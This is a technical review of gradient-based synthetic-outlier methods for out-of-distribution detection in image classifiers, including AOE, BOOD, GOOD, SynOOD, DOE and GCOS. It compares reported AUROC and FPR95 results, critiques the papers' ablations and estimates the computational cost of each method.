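AOE starts from images made by BigGAN, a generative adversarial network that turns a vector of random numbers into an image. In *On Outlier Exposure with Generative Models*, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2022) proposed using such generators to sample unlikely images as outliers, and found that these tend to make a network more robust to OOD data than uniform noise does. Botschen and colleagues sample the random vector with a variance of 2, which produces distorted pictures with the colours and textures of real ones. They trained the generator only on ID images, so the method needs no outside data.

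For each generated image s, AOE computes the energy gradient and takes a single step down it:

x̂ = s − ε · sign(∇E(s))

The classifier then trains on the ordinary outlier-exposure loss, with x̂ as the outlier and λ = ε = 0.5. Botschen and colleagues print the outlier term with its sign reversed, which would train the network to be confident about outliers, but their description and results make clear that this is a misprint.

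The reason for lowering the energy comes from energy-based models, in which lower energy means higher probability density. Each training update lowers the energy of real data and raises the energy of samples from the model. Drawing these samples usually means starting from noise and repeatedly stepping down the energy gradient, with some randomness added. AOE's single step is a crude version of this. *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training* (Yin, Li and Rohde) shows that adversarial training with two classes, real data and altered outliers, is closely related to this procedure. Such adversarial training learns an energy function that models the data's support, the region where data can occur, rather than how common each input is. This supports the general idea behind AOE, though AOE uses a different loss and moves its seeds only once.

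In the experiments, Botschen and colleagues fine-tuned a WideResNet, a common image classifier, that had already learned CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The accuracy cost was low:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| no outliers | 94.6 | 75.5 |
| OE | 94.5 | 75.5 |
| OE with Gaussian noise added to the outliers | 94.5 | 75.0 |
| AOE | 94.4 | 74.8 |

*Accuracy in per cent, from Botschen and colleagues.*

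They also varied the step size ε. On both datasets, AUROC rose with ε, levelled off and then fell slightly. Accuracy fell steadily, but never by more than 0.35 points on CIFAR-10 or 1.0 on CIFAR-100, even at ε = 1. For CIFAR-100, a step of only 0.1 was enough to bring the pre-trained network's energies for generated images close to those for real ones. The default step is five times as long, which suggests that a step's usefulness depends on more than matching the energy of ID data.

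Using more generated images helped, but even a small number gave reasonable results, and the benefit soon levelled off. Botschen and colleagues attribute this to the random cropping and flipping, which turn each image into many. Remaking the pseudo-outliers during training adds further variety. Still, a few starting images cannot come close to covering the space of possible images, so the network must be learning something that also applies to images very different from them.

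The way the images are sampled also made little difference. Results were slightly better with a variance above 1 and stayed nearly the same up to 10. The software library that Botschen and colleagues build on offers ready-made sets of 50,000 such images. The more extreme set uses σ = 50, according to pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.goe*.

Botschen and colleagues also tried altering ID images to raise their energy while keeping their labels. They hoped this would teach the network to accept slightly unusual ID inputs, but it made performance much worse, so they alter only the outliers.

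### How large a step of 0.5 is

The paper gives no scale for ε. A step of 0.5 would be half the range on raw pixels between 0 and 1, but CIFAR classifiers usually receive normalised inputs. The standard preparation for pre-trained CIFAR networks in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.model.wrn* divides the three colour channels by 63.0/255, 62.1/255 and 66.7/255, each roughly a quarter. If AOE takes its step after this division, 0.5 is 12% to 13% of the pixel range, or 31 to 33 brightness levels.

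The normalised scale seems much more likely. On raw pixels, a step of ε = 1 would move every colour value to the end of its range or past it, so clipping would leave only 0s and 1s. The seed would then affect the result only through the gradient, and it would be odd for AUROC to fall only slightly. On the normalised scale, AOE's step is less than half the size of the change ACET allows, but still easily visible.

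### How much of AOE's gain comes from the gradient

Botschen and colleagues compared AOE with outlier exposure on the same generated images, both unaltered and with Gaussian noise added. They tested every network on eight sets of outliers.

| Training | CIFAR-10, MSP | CIFAR-10, energy | CIFAR-100, MSP | CIFAR-100, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no outliers | 89.4 | 86.9 | 79.2 | 81.8 |
| OE | 94.4 | 93.8 | 81.7 | 84.4 |
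| OE with noise | 94.7 | 96.6 | 84.5 | 91.1 |
| AOE | 95.1 | 96.8 | 86.1 | 93.7 |

*Average AUROC in per cent, from Botschen and colleagues.*

AOE is best in every column, but with the energy score, noise supplies most of the gain. On CIFAR-100, AOE improves on plain outlier exposure by 9.3 points, and random noise alone provides 6.7 of them. On CIFAR-10, noise provides 2.8 of the 3.0 points. The case for the gradient is a little stronger with MSP, where noise accounts for 2.8 of the 4.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 of the 0.7 on CIFAR-10.

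The gradient's advantage is surprisingly small, given how much more a sign step can change the score than a random one. If the change in score were what mattered, noise should have been almost useless. It seems more likely that both kinds of alteration help mainly by making the generated images more varied, or by training the network to treat unnatural pixel patterns as signs of an outlier.

The choice of test sets may also inflate the benefit of noise. The average weights eight sets equally, and two of them are Gaussian and uniform noise. The other six are textures, "fooling images" made to trick classifiers, and cropped and resized pictures from Tiny ImageNet and LSUN. If adding noise in training raised AUROC on the two noise sets from 60% to 100%, for example, the average would rise by ten points without any improvement on real images. Botschen and colleagues report that AOE's performance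 on CIFAR-100 varied less between far and near outliers than the alternatives' did, so its gains probably aren't confined to noise.

The noise and gradient steps also differ in size. As the paper writes it, the noise has a variance of ε, so at ε = 0.5 its standard deviation is √0.5, or about 0.71, while the gradient step moves every coordinate by exactly 0.5. At ε = 0.1 the typical noise is more than three times as large as the gradient step. But this cannot explain the whole difference in results, because Botschen and colleagues tried a range of values for ε and found that AOE consistently did better, including at the value where noise did best.

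Chance is harder to rule out, because the error bars in the charts show variation across the eight test sets, not across repeated training runs. Retraining the same network from a different random start could easily shift AUROC by a few tenths of a point, so the 0.2-point difference on CIFAR-10 is no evidence that the gradient helps. The 2.6-point difference on CIFAR-100 is more convincing, but repeated runs are needed to confirm it too.

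With the energy score, AOE has a useful but modest lead over detectors that use no outliers. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector gets an average AUROC of 95.6%, which is 1.2 points below AOE with the energy score but above AOE with MSP. On CIFAR-100, the best detector without outliers is ViM, which combines features and logits. It gets 90.1%, which is 3.6 points below AOE with the energy score but four points above AOE with MSP.

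### Why one step might beat many

Botschen and colleagues also report that FGSM consistently worked better than PGD in training, but they don't give the numbers or the PGD settings. The result is surprising because several small steps should find images with lower energy than one large step within the same limit.

One possible reason is that FGSM makes larger changes. It moves every coordinate with a nonzero gradient by the full ε. In PGD, the sign of a coordinate's gradient can change between steps, so some movement cancels out. For example, if seven of ten steps of 0.05 go up and three go down, the coordinate ends 0.2 from where it started, compared with 0.5 for FGSM. The success of random noise suggests that a large change may matter more than a very low energy.

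Another reason could be that the energy step doesn't match the outlier-exposure loss, which stays the same when all the logits rise equally. Once training has made the probabilities for outliers nearly equal, a step that lowers the energy mostly raises the average of all the logits. A more thorough search might therefore find images with very low energy on which the loss is already close to its minimum. The coarser FGSM step is more likely to also change the differences between logits.

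PGD may also have been too strong for such short fine-tuning. Ten passes with a small learning rate might not be enough for the network to learn to reject the hardest pseudo-outliers without harming what it has already learned. ACET works with 40 steps, but it trains for 100 passes and starts from noise. Hein and colleagues didn't try a single-step version, so their results don't show whether ACET needs the extra steps.

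The size explanation seems the most plausible, since it also accounts for the results with noise. An easy test would be to move every coordinate of the generated images up or down by ε at random. These steps would be exactly as large as the FGSM step but wouldn't use the gradient, so they would be a fairer comparison than Gaussian noise.

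## Gradient steps in feature space and in image generators

AOE and ACET change the pixels of an image. Other methods apply gradient steps to the feature vector that a network computes from an image, and some then use a generator to turn the altered vector back into an image. Gradients can also guide a generator while it is producing an image.

### Why change features instead of pixels

A feature vector has far fewer coordinates than an image. The WideResNet that Karzanov and Detyniecki use has 128 features just before its last layer, whereas even a small CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values. Features also carry more meaning than pixels, so moving a feature vector can take an image from a wolf towards a fox, while changing one pixel makes a dot lighter or darker. Computing the gradient takes less work too, because it only has to pass back through the layers after the features.

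Random steps also compare better with sign steps when there are fewer coordinates. If the gradient points in a random direction, the sign step's advantage over a random step is a factor of about 44 for the CIFAR image and about 9 for the 128 features.

*Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) argues that outliers made in feature space may do little to train the layers that compute the features. These outliers never pass through those layers, so the outlier loss can only train later ones. An altered feature vector may also be one that no image could produce.

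### Gradient ascent for factory inspection

The second drawback matters less when the feature extractor is fixed, as in GLASS. *A Unified Anomaly Synthesis Strategy with Gradient Ascent for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method to find defects in manufactured goods when all the training photographs show flawless items. A pre-trained network turns each photograph into a grid of feature vectors, one for each small region, and a trainable layer adapts them to the product. A small discriminator network then learns to output 0 for normal regions and 1 for defects.

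GLASS makes a pseudo-outlier from a normal feature vector in three steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.015 to every coordinate.
2. Follow the gradient that raises the discriminator's loss for the label "defect". This makes the vector look more normal to the discriminator. Dividing the gradient by its length keeps the step size constant.
3. If the result is less than 1 from its seed, stretch the change to length 1. If it is more than 2 away, shrink the change to length 2.

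This is almost the same method as DROCC's, applied to features. GLASS also trains on photographs with textures pasted onto them, which supply more obvious defects. Chen and colleagues tested the parts of GLASS on MVTec AD, a standard set of product photographs, and on two sets of faint defects, one of real defects that people picked out by hand and one of artificial defects.

| Training outliers | MVTec AD | Real faint defects | Artificial faint defects |
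|---|---|---|---|
| pasted textures | 98.2 | 97.4 | 94.4 |
| textures and noisy features | 99.5 | 98.7 | 94.6 |
| the same, with gradient steps | 99.6 | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| the same, with gradient steps and distance limits | 99.7 | 99.6 | 95.6 |

*AUROC in per cent for whole images, from Chen and colleagues.*

The gradient adds only 0.1 to 0.4 points, and the distance limits add as much or more. The gradient is more useful for locating defects. On a measure of how well the detector outlines each damaged region, the gradient adds 1.2 points on MVTec AD and 1.8 on the artificial defects, compared with 0.5 and 0.8 for the limits. The ablation doesn't test noisy features with distance limits but no gradient, so some of the full method's benefit might not require gradient steps.

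The artificial defects are also a slightly unfair test, because Chen and colleagues made them with the same texture-pasting formula they use in training. A detector trained only on noisy features gets 84.1% on them, ten points less than one trained only on textures, but it does better than the texture-only detector on the other two sets.

### BOOD: crossing a class boundary and drawing the result

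*BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) converts altered features into images, so every layer of the detector can learn from them. It uses Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text prompts. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, turns each prompt into a series of embeddings (vectors that represent the words), which Stable Diffusion takes as input.

To make image features usable in a prompt, Liao and colleagues train an image encoder with the loss

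−log [ exp(Γ(y) · z) / Σⱼ exp(Γ(yⱼ) · z) ]

where z is the image's feature vector, scaled to length 1, and Γ(y) is the CLIP embedding of the class name y. A photograph of a wolf then has features close to the embedding of "wolf". BOOD makes its pseudo-outliers as follows:

1. Starting from the features of each training image, take sign-gradient steps of 0.015 that raise the classification loss. Stop when the predicted class changes, or after 100 steps.
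2. Keep the 5% of features that needed the fewest steps.
3. Move these across the boundary and then c = 2 steps further.
4. Put each result in the prompt in place of the class name, and let Stable Diffusion draw it.

CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so the second step leaves 2,500 seeds. Liao and colleagues generate 100,000 pictures, an average of 40 per seed. They then train a new classifier that also learns to separate the energies of real training images from those of the generated pictures.

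The main comparison for BOOD is with DreamOOD, an earlier method that also decodes features with a diffusion model. DreamOOD samples its features from unlikely regions instead of moving them across a boundary. On CIFAR-100, BOOD lowers average FPR95 from 40.31% to 10.67%. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the drop is only from 38.76% to 35.37%.

| Training data | Test outliers | DreamOOD | BOOD |
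|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 58.8 | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Places scenes | 70.9 | 40.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN scenes | 24.3 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | iSUN scenes | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | textures | 46.6 | 5.1 |
| ImageNet-100 | iNaturalist plants and animals | 24.1 | 18.3 |
| ImageNet-100 | Places scenes | 39.9 | 33.3 |
| ImageNet-100 | SUN scenes | 36.9 | 37.9 |
| ImageNet-100 | textures | 54.0 | 51.9 |

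*FPR95 in per cent, from Liao and colleagues.*

On textures, BOOD makes nearly 90% fewer errors than DreamOOD when the training data is CIFAR-100, but almost no fewer when it is ImageNet-100. The images BOOD generates are meant to lie between known classes, so they should help most with near outliers, such as CIFAR-10 images for a CIFAR-100 classifier. However, the CIFAR-100 tests contain only scenes, textures and house numbers.

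### Which part of BOOD matters

Liao and colleagues also trained detectors with parts of the method removed.

| Pseudo-outliers | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| boundary features, not moved | 99.61 | 7.83 |
| randomly chosen features, moved across the boundary | 44.26 | 89.79 |
| boundary features, moved across the boundary | 10.67 | 97.42 |
| DreamOOD | 40.31 | 90.15 |

*In per cent, from Liao and colleagues.*

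Moving randomly chosen features across the boundary works slightly worse than DreamOOD, so BOOD's whole advantage over DreamOOD depends on choosing seeds that are already close to a boundary. BOOD finds those seeds by counting gradient steps, but a rule that takes less compute, such as choosing the images with the lowest softmax confidence, might find many of the same ones. The ablation doesn't include such a rule, or random steps from the boundary features, so it is unclear how much the gradient contributes to choosing the seeds or to moving them.

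Liao and colleagues say selection matters because features near a boundary are more sensitive to perturbation. The distance travelled may also matter. A feature near the boundary has to move only a little, but one deep inside its class needs many steps to get out, and each step changes nearly all of its coordinates. It may end up unlike any embedding that Stable Diffusion has learned to turn into an image.

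The first row shows that mislabelled pseudo-outliers can severely damage a detector. Without the move, Stable Diffusion generates ordinary members of the known classes, and the detector learns to treat familiar content as a sign of an outlier. Its AUROC of 7.83% means it almost always ranks real outliers as more familiar than ID images. Classification accuracy was still 76.5%, about a point below the full method's, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

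This failure also rules out the simple explanation that BOOD works only because its detector learns to recognise artefacts of generated pictures. If that were true, the unmoved features should have worked just as well.

### Crossing into another known class

A classifier has no gap between its classes, so a feature vector that leaves the region for "wolf" enters the region for another class, such as "fox", and may then represent an ordinary fox.

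For example, suppose there are two classes whose logits are the two coordinates of the feature vector. A seed at (0.55, 0.45) belongs to the first class by a margin of 0.10. Each sign step of 0.015 lowers the first coordinate and raises the second, so the margin changes by 0.03. After four steps the vector is at (0.49, 0.51), just across the boundary, and two more steps take it to (0.46, 0.54). It now belongs to the second class by a margin of 0.08, almost as large as the seed's margin for the first. The seed came from a real image, so a real image of the second class could easily have the features that BOOD labels as an outlier.

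Liao and colleagues acknowledge this risk, warning that a large c may push features into the ID region. Their example pictures gradually turn into other classes as c grows. They tried values from 0 to 5 and found that 2 worked best. They also note that the classifier can make mistakes on unfamiliar features, so it may be wrong about whether a feature has crossed the boundary.

The problem is probably less serious in practice than in the example. A feature vector with hundreds of coordinates can have the right logits for a fox and still differ from the features of real foxes. In the ablation, labelling ordinary class members as outliers ruins the detector, so most of BOOD's pictures cannot be ordinary foxes. Some still could be, so it would be sensible to discard pictures that a separate classifier confidently recognises.

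### GOOD: steering a picture away from the training data

In *GOOD*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticise methods that alter text embeddings. They argue that a small change to an embedding can have a large and unpredictable effect on the picture, and that such changes mostly affect what a picture shows and neglect differences in style. Their sampler instead applies the gradient to the picture itself while the generator is producing it.

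A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step. From the noisy picture xₜ, it can also estimate what the finished picture x̂ will look like. GOOD gives this estimate to an ordinary classifier, computes an outlier score G and adds two gradients to the generator's usual step:

xₜ₋₁ = usual step + a · ρ · ∇G(x̂) with respect to xₜ + b · μ · ∇G(x̂) with respect to x̂

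The factors a and b depend on how much noise remains, while ρ and μ set the steering strength. The first gradient passes back through the diffusion model, and the second stops at the estimated picture. Neither the generator nor the classifier needs retraining.

Gao and colleagues use two scores for G. One is the energy, which tends to produce surreal colours and distorted scenes. The other is the distance from the picture's features to those of the k-th nearest training image, which tends to produce realistic pictures with unusual textures or poses. The prompt names a known class, so the picture starts near the training data, and raising either score moves it away.

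The steering, like a gradient step, can be too weak or too strong, so Gao and colleagues mix many strengths, much as Tyree and colleagues drew random step lengths for their toy problems. They combine five values of ρ with five of μ for the energy and use seven strengths for the feature distance. This produces 23,000 pictures in total.

In one experiment, they tested whether steering leads into other known classes. They trained a classifier on five CIFAR-10 classes and steered a generator trained on all ten. In a two-dimensional map, the steered pictures moved away from the five known classes and towards unfamiliar regions. Such maps can distort distances, but this is at least the right kind of test, because the five held-out classes are real near outliers.

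On ImageNet-100, GOOD reports an average FPR95 of 17.7%, half of BOOD's 35.4% on the same test sets. Most of this lead comes from a new outlier score that combines the energy with the feature distance. The weight given to each depends on how the distances in the whole test set differ from those of ID images, which can't be computed when images arrive one at a time. With the energy alone as the score, GOOD gets 30.8%, so its fair lead over BOOD is about 4.5 points. Steering by energy alone gives 32.2% and steering by feature distance alone gives 32.9%, so steering by both helps only a little.

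BOOD does better than GOOD on CIFAR-100, with an average FPR95 of 10.7% against GOOD's best of 19.5%, although Gao and colleagues leave BOOD out of that comparison. GOOD gets 19.5% with a generator that produces images of 128 by 128 pixels. A larger generator that produces images of 512 by 512 pixels gives 25.7%, probably because shrinking them to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels loses too much detail.

### SynOOD: changing the starting noise

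In *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) present SynOOD, a method that tries to replace the subject of a training photograph while keeping the setting. A language model that can read images first lists the background objects, which for a photograph of a panda might include bamboo, leaves and a railing. A diffusion model then redraws the photograph with this list as the prompt. SynOOD uses a classifier to compute the new picture's energy, and uses the energy's gradient to change the random noise from which the drawing started. It repeats the redrawing three times.

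The exact gradient would have to pass back through every denoising step. Li and colleagues replace that part of the calculation with a constant, as if any change to the starting noise carried straight through to the image. This saves a lot of computation but makes the gradient only approximate.

It isn't clear whether SynOOD moves images toward the in-distribution data or away from it. The printed loss is a constant plus the energy, and the update reduces this loss, so the image should become more familiar to the classifier. But Li and colleagues describe the subject gradually disappearing, which suggests that the energy should rise. If the formula is right, SynOOD starts with an image that the prompt has already made OOD and moves it toward the in-distribution data.

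SynOOD uses its pictures to fine-tune a CLIP-based detector, which compares each image with the names of the known classes and with thousands of other words. The known classes are all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but the fine-tuning uses only about 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Fine-tuning with SynOOD's pictures lowers average FPR95 from 25.4% to 14.3%. Nearly all of the gain comes from Places scenes and textures, while the results on iNaturalist and SUN hardly change.

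Pictures generated from text alone, without gradients, give 21.9%. This comparison is weak evidence of the gradient's effect because the text-only pictures don't start from training photographs. Redrawing the same photographs without changing the noise would be a better control.

Li and colleagues also test on near outliers, which the BOOD tests did not include. On the OpenOOD benchmark, AUROC rises from 75.5% to 77.6% on near outliers and from 94.3% to 96.2% on far ones. The gain on near outliers is modest for a method designed to produce them, and some classifiers trained on all of ImageNet get 79% to 82%.

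### Changing the weights instead of the outliers

Wang and colleagues start from collected outliers but never compute an altered image. Their method, distributional-agnostic outlier exposure (DOE), changes the network's weights slightly and then runs the original outliers through it. This can have the same effect as changing the outliers. If a unit multiplies an input of 3 by a weight of 2, raising the weight by 10% gives 6.6, the same as leaving the weight alone and raising the input to 3.3. For a whole layer with weight matrix W,

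W(I + αA)x = W(x + αAx)

so the altered layer treats x as the original layer would treat x + αAx. Changing a deeper layer has the same effect as transforming the features that enter it. Wang and colleagues extend the result to the original inputs of a ReLU network, but their theorem requires every weight matrix to be invertible. Real classifiers don't meet this condition, because their layers reduce thousands of pixel values to a few logits.

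For each batch, DOE takes one gradient step in the weights to find a change that makes the network handle the outliers badly. It then updates the network using the outlier loss measured with the altered weights. The search looks for a large regret, which is the loss minus the lowest loss that any weights could achieve on the same outliers. It uses regret rather than the loss alone because some transformed outliers might be impossible to learn. Computing the lowest loss would be too slow, so DOE estimates the regret from how quickly the loss changes when all the logits are scaled up or down.

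DOE uses one weight change to transform every outlier in the batch, so it cannot tailor the transformation to each image as FGSM does. But it can produce more complicated transformations than FGSM, which adds a limited amount to each pixel. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-100, using Tiny ImageNet as the training outliers.

| Training | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| OE | 45.7 | 87.6 |
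| OE with adversarial changes to inputs | 45.2 | 90.5 |
| OE with uniform random changes to weights | 32.5 | 91.6 |
| DOE | 25.4 | 94.0 |

*In per cent, from Wang and colleagues.*

Adversarial changes to the inputs raise AUROC by almost three points but hardly affect FPR95. Random changes to the weights account for 13 of DOE's 20-point improvement in FPR95, and the gradient search adds the other seven. As in Botschen and colleagues' experiments, random variation provides most of the gain, but here the search also contributes substantially. DOE also helps with near outliers, lowering FPR95 from 53.6% to 41.6% for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on CIFAR-100 images.

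### Searching along fixed directions

Karzanov and Detyniecki's Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis (GCOS) works in feature space without input gradients. For each class, it finds the directions that explain most of the variation in the features, typically 90%, and sets them aside. It then starts at the class mean μ and moves along one of the remaining directions v:

z = μ + αv

Real features vary little in these directions, so even a short move produces something unusual. To choose α, GCOS uses a binary search to find the points where the Mahalanobis distance equals the 95th and 99th percentiles for held-out images of the class, then picks a random point between them. A squared distance of 16, for instance, corresponds to a move of 0.8 if the features have a variance of 0.04 along v, but only 0.4 if the variance is 0.01.

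The search works because the Mahalanobis distance always increases along such a line. Karzanov and Detyniecki found that the energy does not always increase, especially early in training, so they use energy only in the loss and as the outlier score. They also point out that GCOS covers places that boundary methods miss. An outlier can lie beyond a class on the side facing away from neighbouring classes, where a classifier may be very confident. Boundary methods produce no examples there because they cross the boundary between two classes.

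GCOS was tested mainly on near outliers. The comparison includes VOS, which samples unlikely points from a Gaussian fitted to each class's features, and NCIS, an extension of DreamOOD that models the shape of each class more flexibly.

| Test outliers | No outliers in training | VOS | DreamOOD | NCIS | GCOS | GCOS, mean of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| digits in new colours | 85.6 | 94.7 | 96.0 | 96.7 | 99.5 | 92.9 |
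| unfamiliar dog breeds | 88.4 | 99.3 | 79.0 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 97.4 |
| defective products | 94.9 | 80.4 | 94.7 | 96.5 | 95.6 | 98.7 |
| other eye diseases | 69.7 | 70.5 | 73.4 | 75.3 | 79.2 | 76.6 |
| mean | 84.6 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 | 91.4 |

*AUROC in per cent, from Karzanov and Detyniecki. The last row averages the four tests.*

GCOS has the highest average in the main comparison, but its average over five runs is slightly below NCIS's 92.0%. On this evidence, the two methods perform about equally well, and GCOS doesn't need an image generator.

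Karzanov and Detyniecki don't compare GCOS with BOOD, but both papers test on some of the same outliers and include VOS, which gives a common reference point.

| Method | CIFAR-100, Places | CIFAR-100, textures | ImageNet-100, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS, tested by Karzanov and Detyniecki | 84.0 | 84.5 | 28.4 |
| GCOS | 84.5 | 78.0 | 27.6 |
| VOS, tested by Liao and colleagues | 84.6 | 75.4 | 49.0 |
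| BOOD | 40.6 | 5.1 | 35.4 |

*FPR95 in per cent, from Karzanov and Detyniecki and Liao and colleagues.*

On ImageNet-100, GCOS's reported score is almost eight points better than BOOD's, but VOS is also about 20 points better in Karzanov and Detyniecki's experiments than in Liao and colleagues'. This is probably because Karzanov and Detyniecki start from a network that has already learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes. GCOS improves on VOS by less than one point, while BOOD improves on it by nearly 14, although VOS was much weaker in the BOOD experiments.

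The CIFAR-100 results are easier to compare because VOS does about equally well on Places in both papers. There BOOD halves the error rate, while GCOS doesn't improve it. This doesn't mean that gradients are better than fixed directions, since BOOD also benefits from what Stable Diffusion learned from its training images. DreamOOD, which uses a diffusion model without BOOD's gradient steps, has error rates of 70.9% on Places and 46.6% on textures, also much better than GCOS. But a generator doesn't always help. On the unfamiliar dog breeds, DreamOOD's AUROC is nine points lower than that of a network trained without outliers, and Liao and colleagues expect BOOD to perform worse when the ID data differ greatly from what the generator was trained on.

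## What the extra gradients cost

BOOD, GCOS and AOE all train on artificial outliers, but they use very different amounts of computation to make them. For methods that take gradient steps on images, the amount depends mainly on how many times each image passes through the network, so counting these passes gives a rough estimate without running the method.

### The cost of one gradient

A forward pass on one batch of images takes some amount of compute, F, and the backward pass that training also requires takes about 2F. Hobbhahn and Sevilla (2021), of the research group Epoch AI, derive this ratio by counting operations. In the forward pass, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. The backward pass requires two multiplications of the same size for each layer, one to compute the gradient for the layer's weights and one to compute the gradient for its input, which is passed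 back to the previous layer. The ratio of backward to forward compute can range from 1 to 3, but it is close to 2 for deep networks trained on large batches.

Altering an image requires the gradient for the image but not for the weights, so a method can skip about half of the backward pass. One input gradient takes about 2F of compute, with F for the forward pass and about F for the backward pass.

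Common code may use 3F instead. The simplest way to get an input gradient is to run the ordinary backward pass and discard the weight gradients it also computes. Programmers can avoid this waste by having the software compute only the input gradient.

Ordinary adversarial training with k PGD steps should take (3 + 2k)F or (3 + 3k)F, depending on the estimate, compared with 3F for training on unaltered images. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) timed this training in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, and their measured times fall between the two estimates.

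| Training data | PGD steps | Estimate at 2F per gradient | Estimate at 3F per gradient | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 6.4 |

*Training time as a multiple of training on unaltered images. The last column comes from Shafahi and colleagues' times.*

### Totals for outlier exposure

If every batch of ID images comes with an equally large batch of outliers, outlier exposure requires 6F, because the network trains on twice as many images. Each gradient step on the outliers adds 2F.

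| Training | Total | Multiple of ordinary training | Multiple of OE | Total at 3F per gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 3F | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3F |
| OE | 6F | 2.0 | 1.0 | 6F |
| OE, one FGSM step | 8F | 2.7 | 1.3 | 9F |
| OE, 10 PGD steps on ID data and outliers | 46F | 15.3 | 7.7 | 66F |
| OE, 40 PGD steps on outliers | 86F | 28.7 | 14.3 | 126F |

*Estimates from counting operations, not measured times.*

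AOE corresponds to the third row and ACET to the last. DROCC, with its default of 50 steps, would take 106F of compute, or 35 times as much as ordinary training.

Running time also depends on how fully a network uses the processor. Epoch AI found that most networks used between 30% and 75% of a graphics processor's capacity, so the same number of operations could take 2.5 times as long on one network as on another.

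### Ways to lower the cost

The outlier batch doesn't have to be as large as the ID batch. With r outliers for every ID image and k gradient steps, the total is

3F + r(3 + 2k)F

With one outlier for every four ID images, 40 steps require 23.75F instead of 86F. One step requires 4.25F, less than plain outlier exposure with a full outlier batch.

Short fine-tuning saves even more computation. Suppose a classifier has already trained for 100 passes through the data, at 3F per batch. Ten more passes with AOE would add 27% to the total computation, and the first three, which bring most of the improvement, would add only 8%. Ten passes with 40 PGD steps would take almost three times as much computation as the original training. Gao and colleagues also start from a trained classifier, but they train GOOD's detector for longer, with 50 passes on ImageNet-100 and 200 on CIFAR-100.

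Another option is to make the outliers once and store them. If 40 gradient steps produce outliers that are reused for 100 passes over the training data, the average compute for those steps falls from 80F to 0.8F per batch. However, stored outliers become easier for the network as it learns. This problem can be severe in classification, as Rivas and Frank's results with fixed adversarial copies show.

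A method that alters features needs gradients only through the layers after them. In BOOD, those layers just compare each feature vector with one embedding per class. Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes embeddings with 768 coordinates, so with 100 classes a gradient step needs about 300,000 operations. Even if all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images needed the maximum of 100 steps, the total would be about 1.5 trillion operations, which a modern graphics processor can do in less than a second.

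### Memory and waiting time

The backward pass uses values from the forward pass, so the program has to keep them in memory until then. The tutorial *Backward Pass* explains that this is why training needs much more memory than running a network. Adding as many outliers as ID images to each batch roughly doubles the memory for the stored values, unless the program processes the ID images and outliers separately and adds their gradients.

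Taking 40 gradient steps needs about as much memory as taking one, because the program can discard the stored values after each step. It can discard them because the weight update treats the finished pseudo-outlier as a constant. If the update also had to account for how the search depends on the weights, the program would have to keep the values from all 40 steps.

Computing an input gradient can take less memory than a weight update. Computing the gradient for a layer's weights requires the layer's input, while computing the gradient for the input requires only the weights, which are already in memory, and a record of which ReLU units were active.

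Time is harder to save, because each step starts where the previous one ended. With 40 steps, the network has to complete 40 forward and 40 backward passes in sequence before it can train on the result. Additional processors can split up the images in a batch, but the steps for each image must still run in order. Stored outliers avoid this wait during training, and they are easy to produce in parallel, since ten machines could each make a tenth of them.

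### Measured costs of BOOD and GOOD

Liao and colleagues report how long each stage of BOOD takes and compare it with DreamOOD.

| Stage | DreamOOD | BOOD |
|---|---|---|
| training the image encoder | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| making outlier features | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| generating pictures | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| training the detector | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| total | 16.66 | 16.72 |

*Approximate hours, from Liao and colleagues.*

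BOOD takes six minutes to make the outlier features, including all the gradient steps, which is only 0.6% of its total time. Six minutes is still far longer than the operation count suggests. Many small operations use a processor inefficiently, and the program may also spend time loading images and computing their features. Faster gradients would barely reduce the total time. Generating half as many pictures would save almost four hours, although the detector might then perform worse.

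The pictures also account for nearly all of BOOD's storage. On CIFAR-100, they take up 11.7 GB. Its outlier features take up 7.32 MB, compared with 2.9 GB for DreamOOD's features.

GOOD's gradients take much more compute because they pass through the image generator. Gao and colleagues report that generating a guided 512 by 512 pixel image takes about 5.7 times as long as generating one with neither guidance nor a prompt. Most of this is explained by the compute used at each step. GOOD runs the diffusion network twice, once with the prompt and once without, and then computes a gradient through both runs. This takes about 4F, where F is the compute for one run of the diffusion network, and the classifier adds more.

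GOOD makes up for this by using 23,000 pictures instead of BOOD's 100,000. Its pictures take as long to generate as about 131,000 unguided ones. If BOOD runs the network once per step, GOOD spends about a third more time on generation. But BOOD also uses prompts, as GOOD does. If it too runs the network twice per step, as is common with Stable Diffusion, its pictures take as long as 200,000 unguided ones, and GOOD needs about a third less time. Gao and colleagues' conclusion that GOOD's total generation time is comparable or lower therefore seems reasonable.

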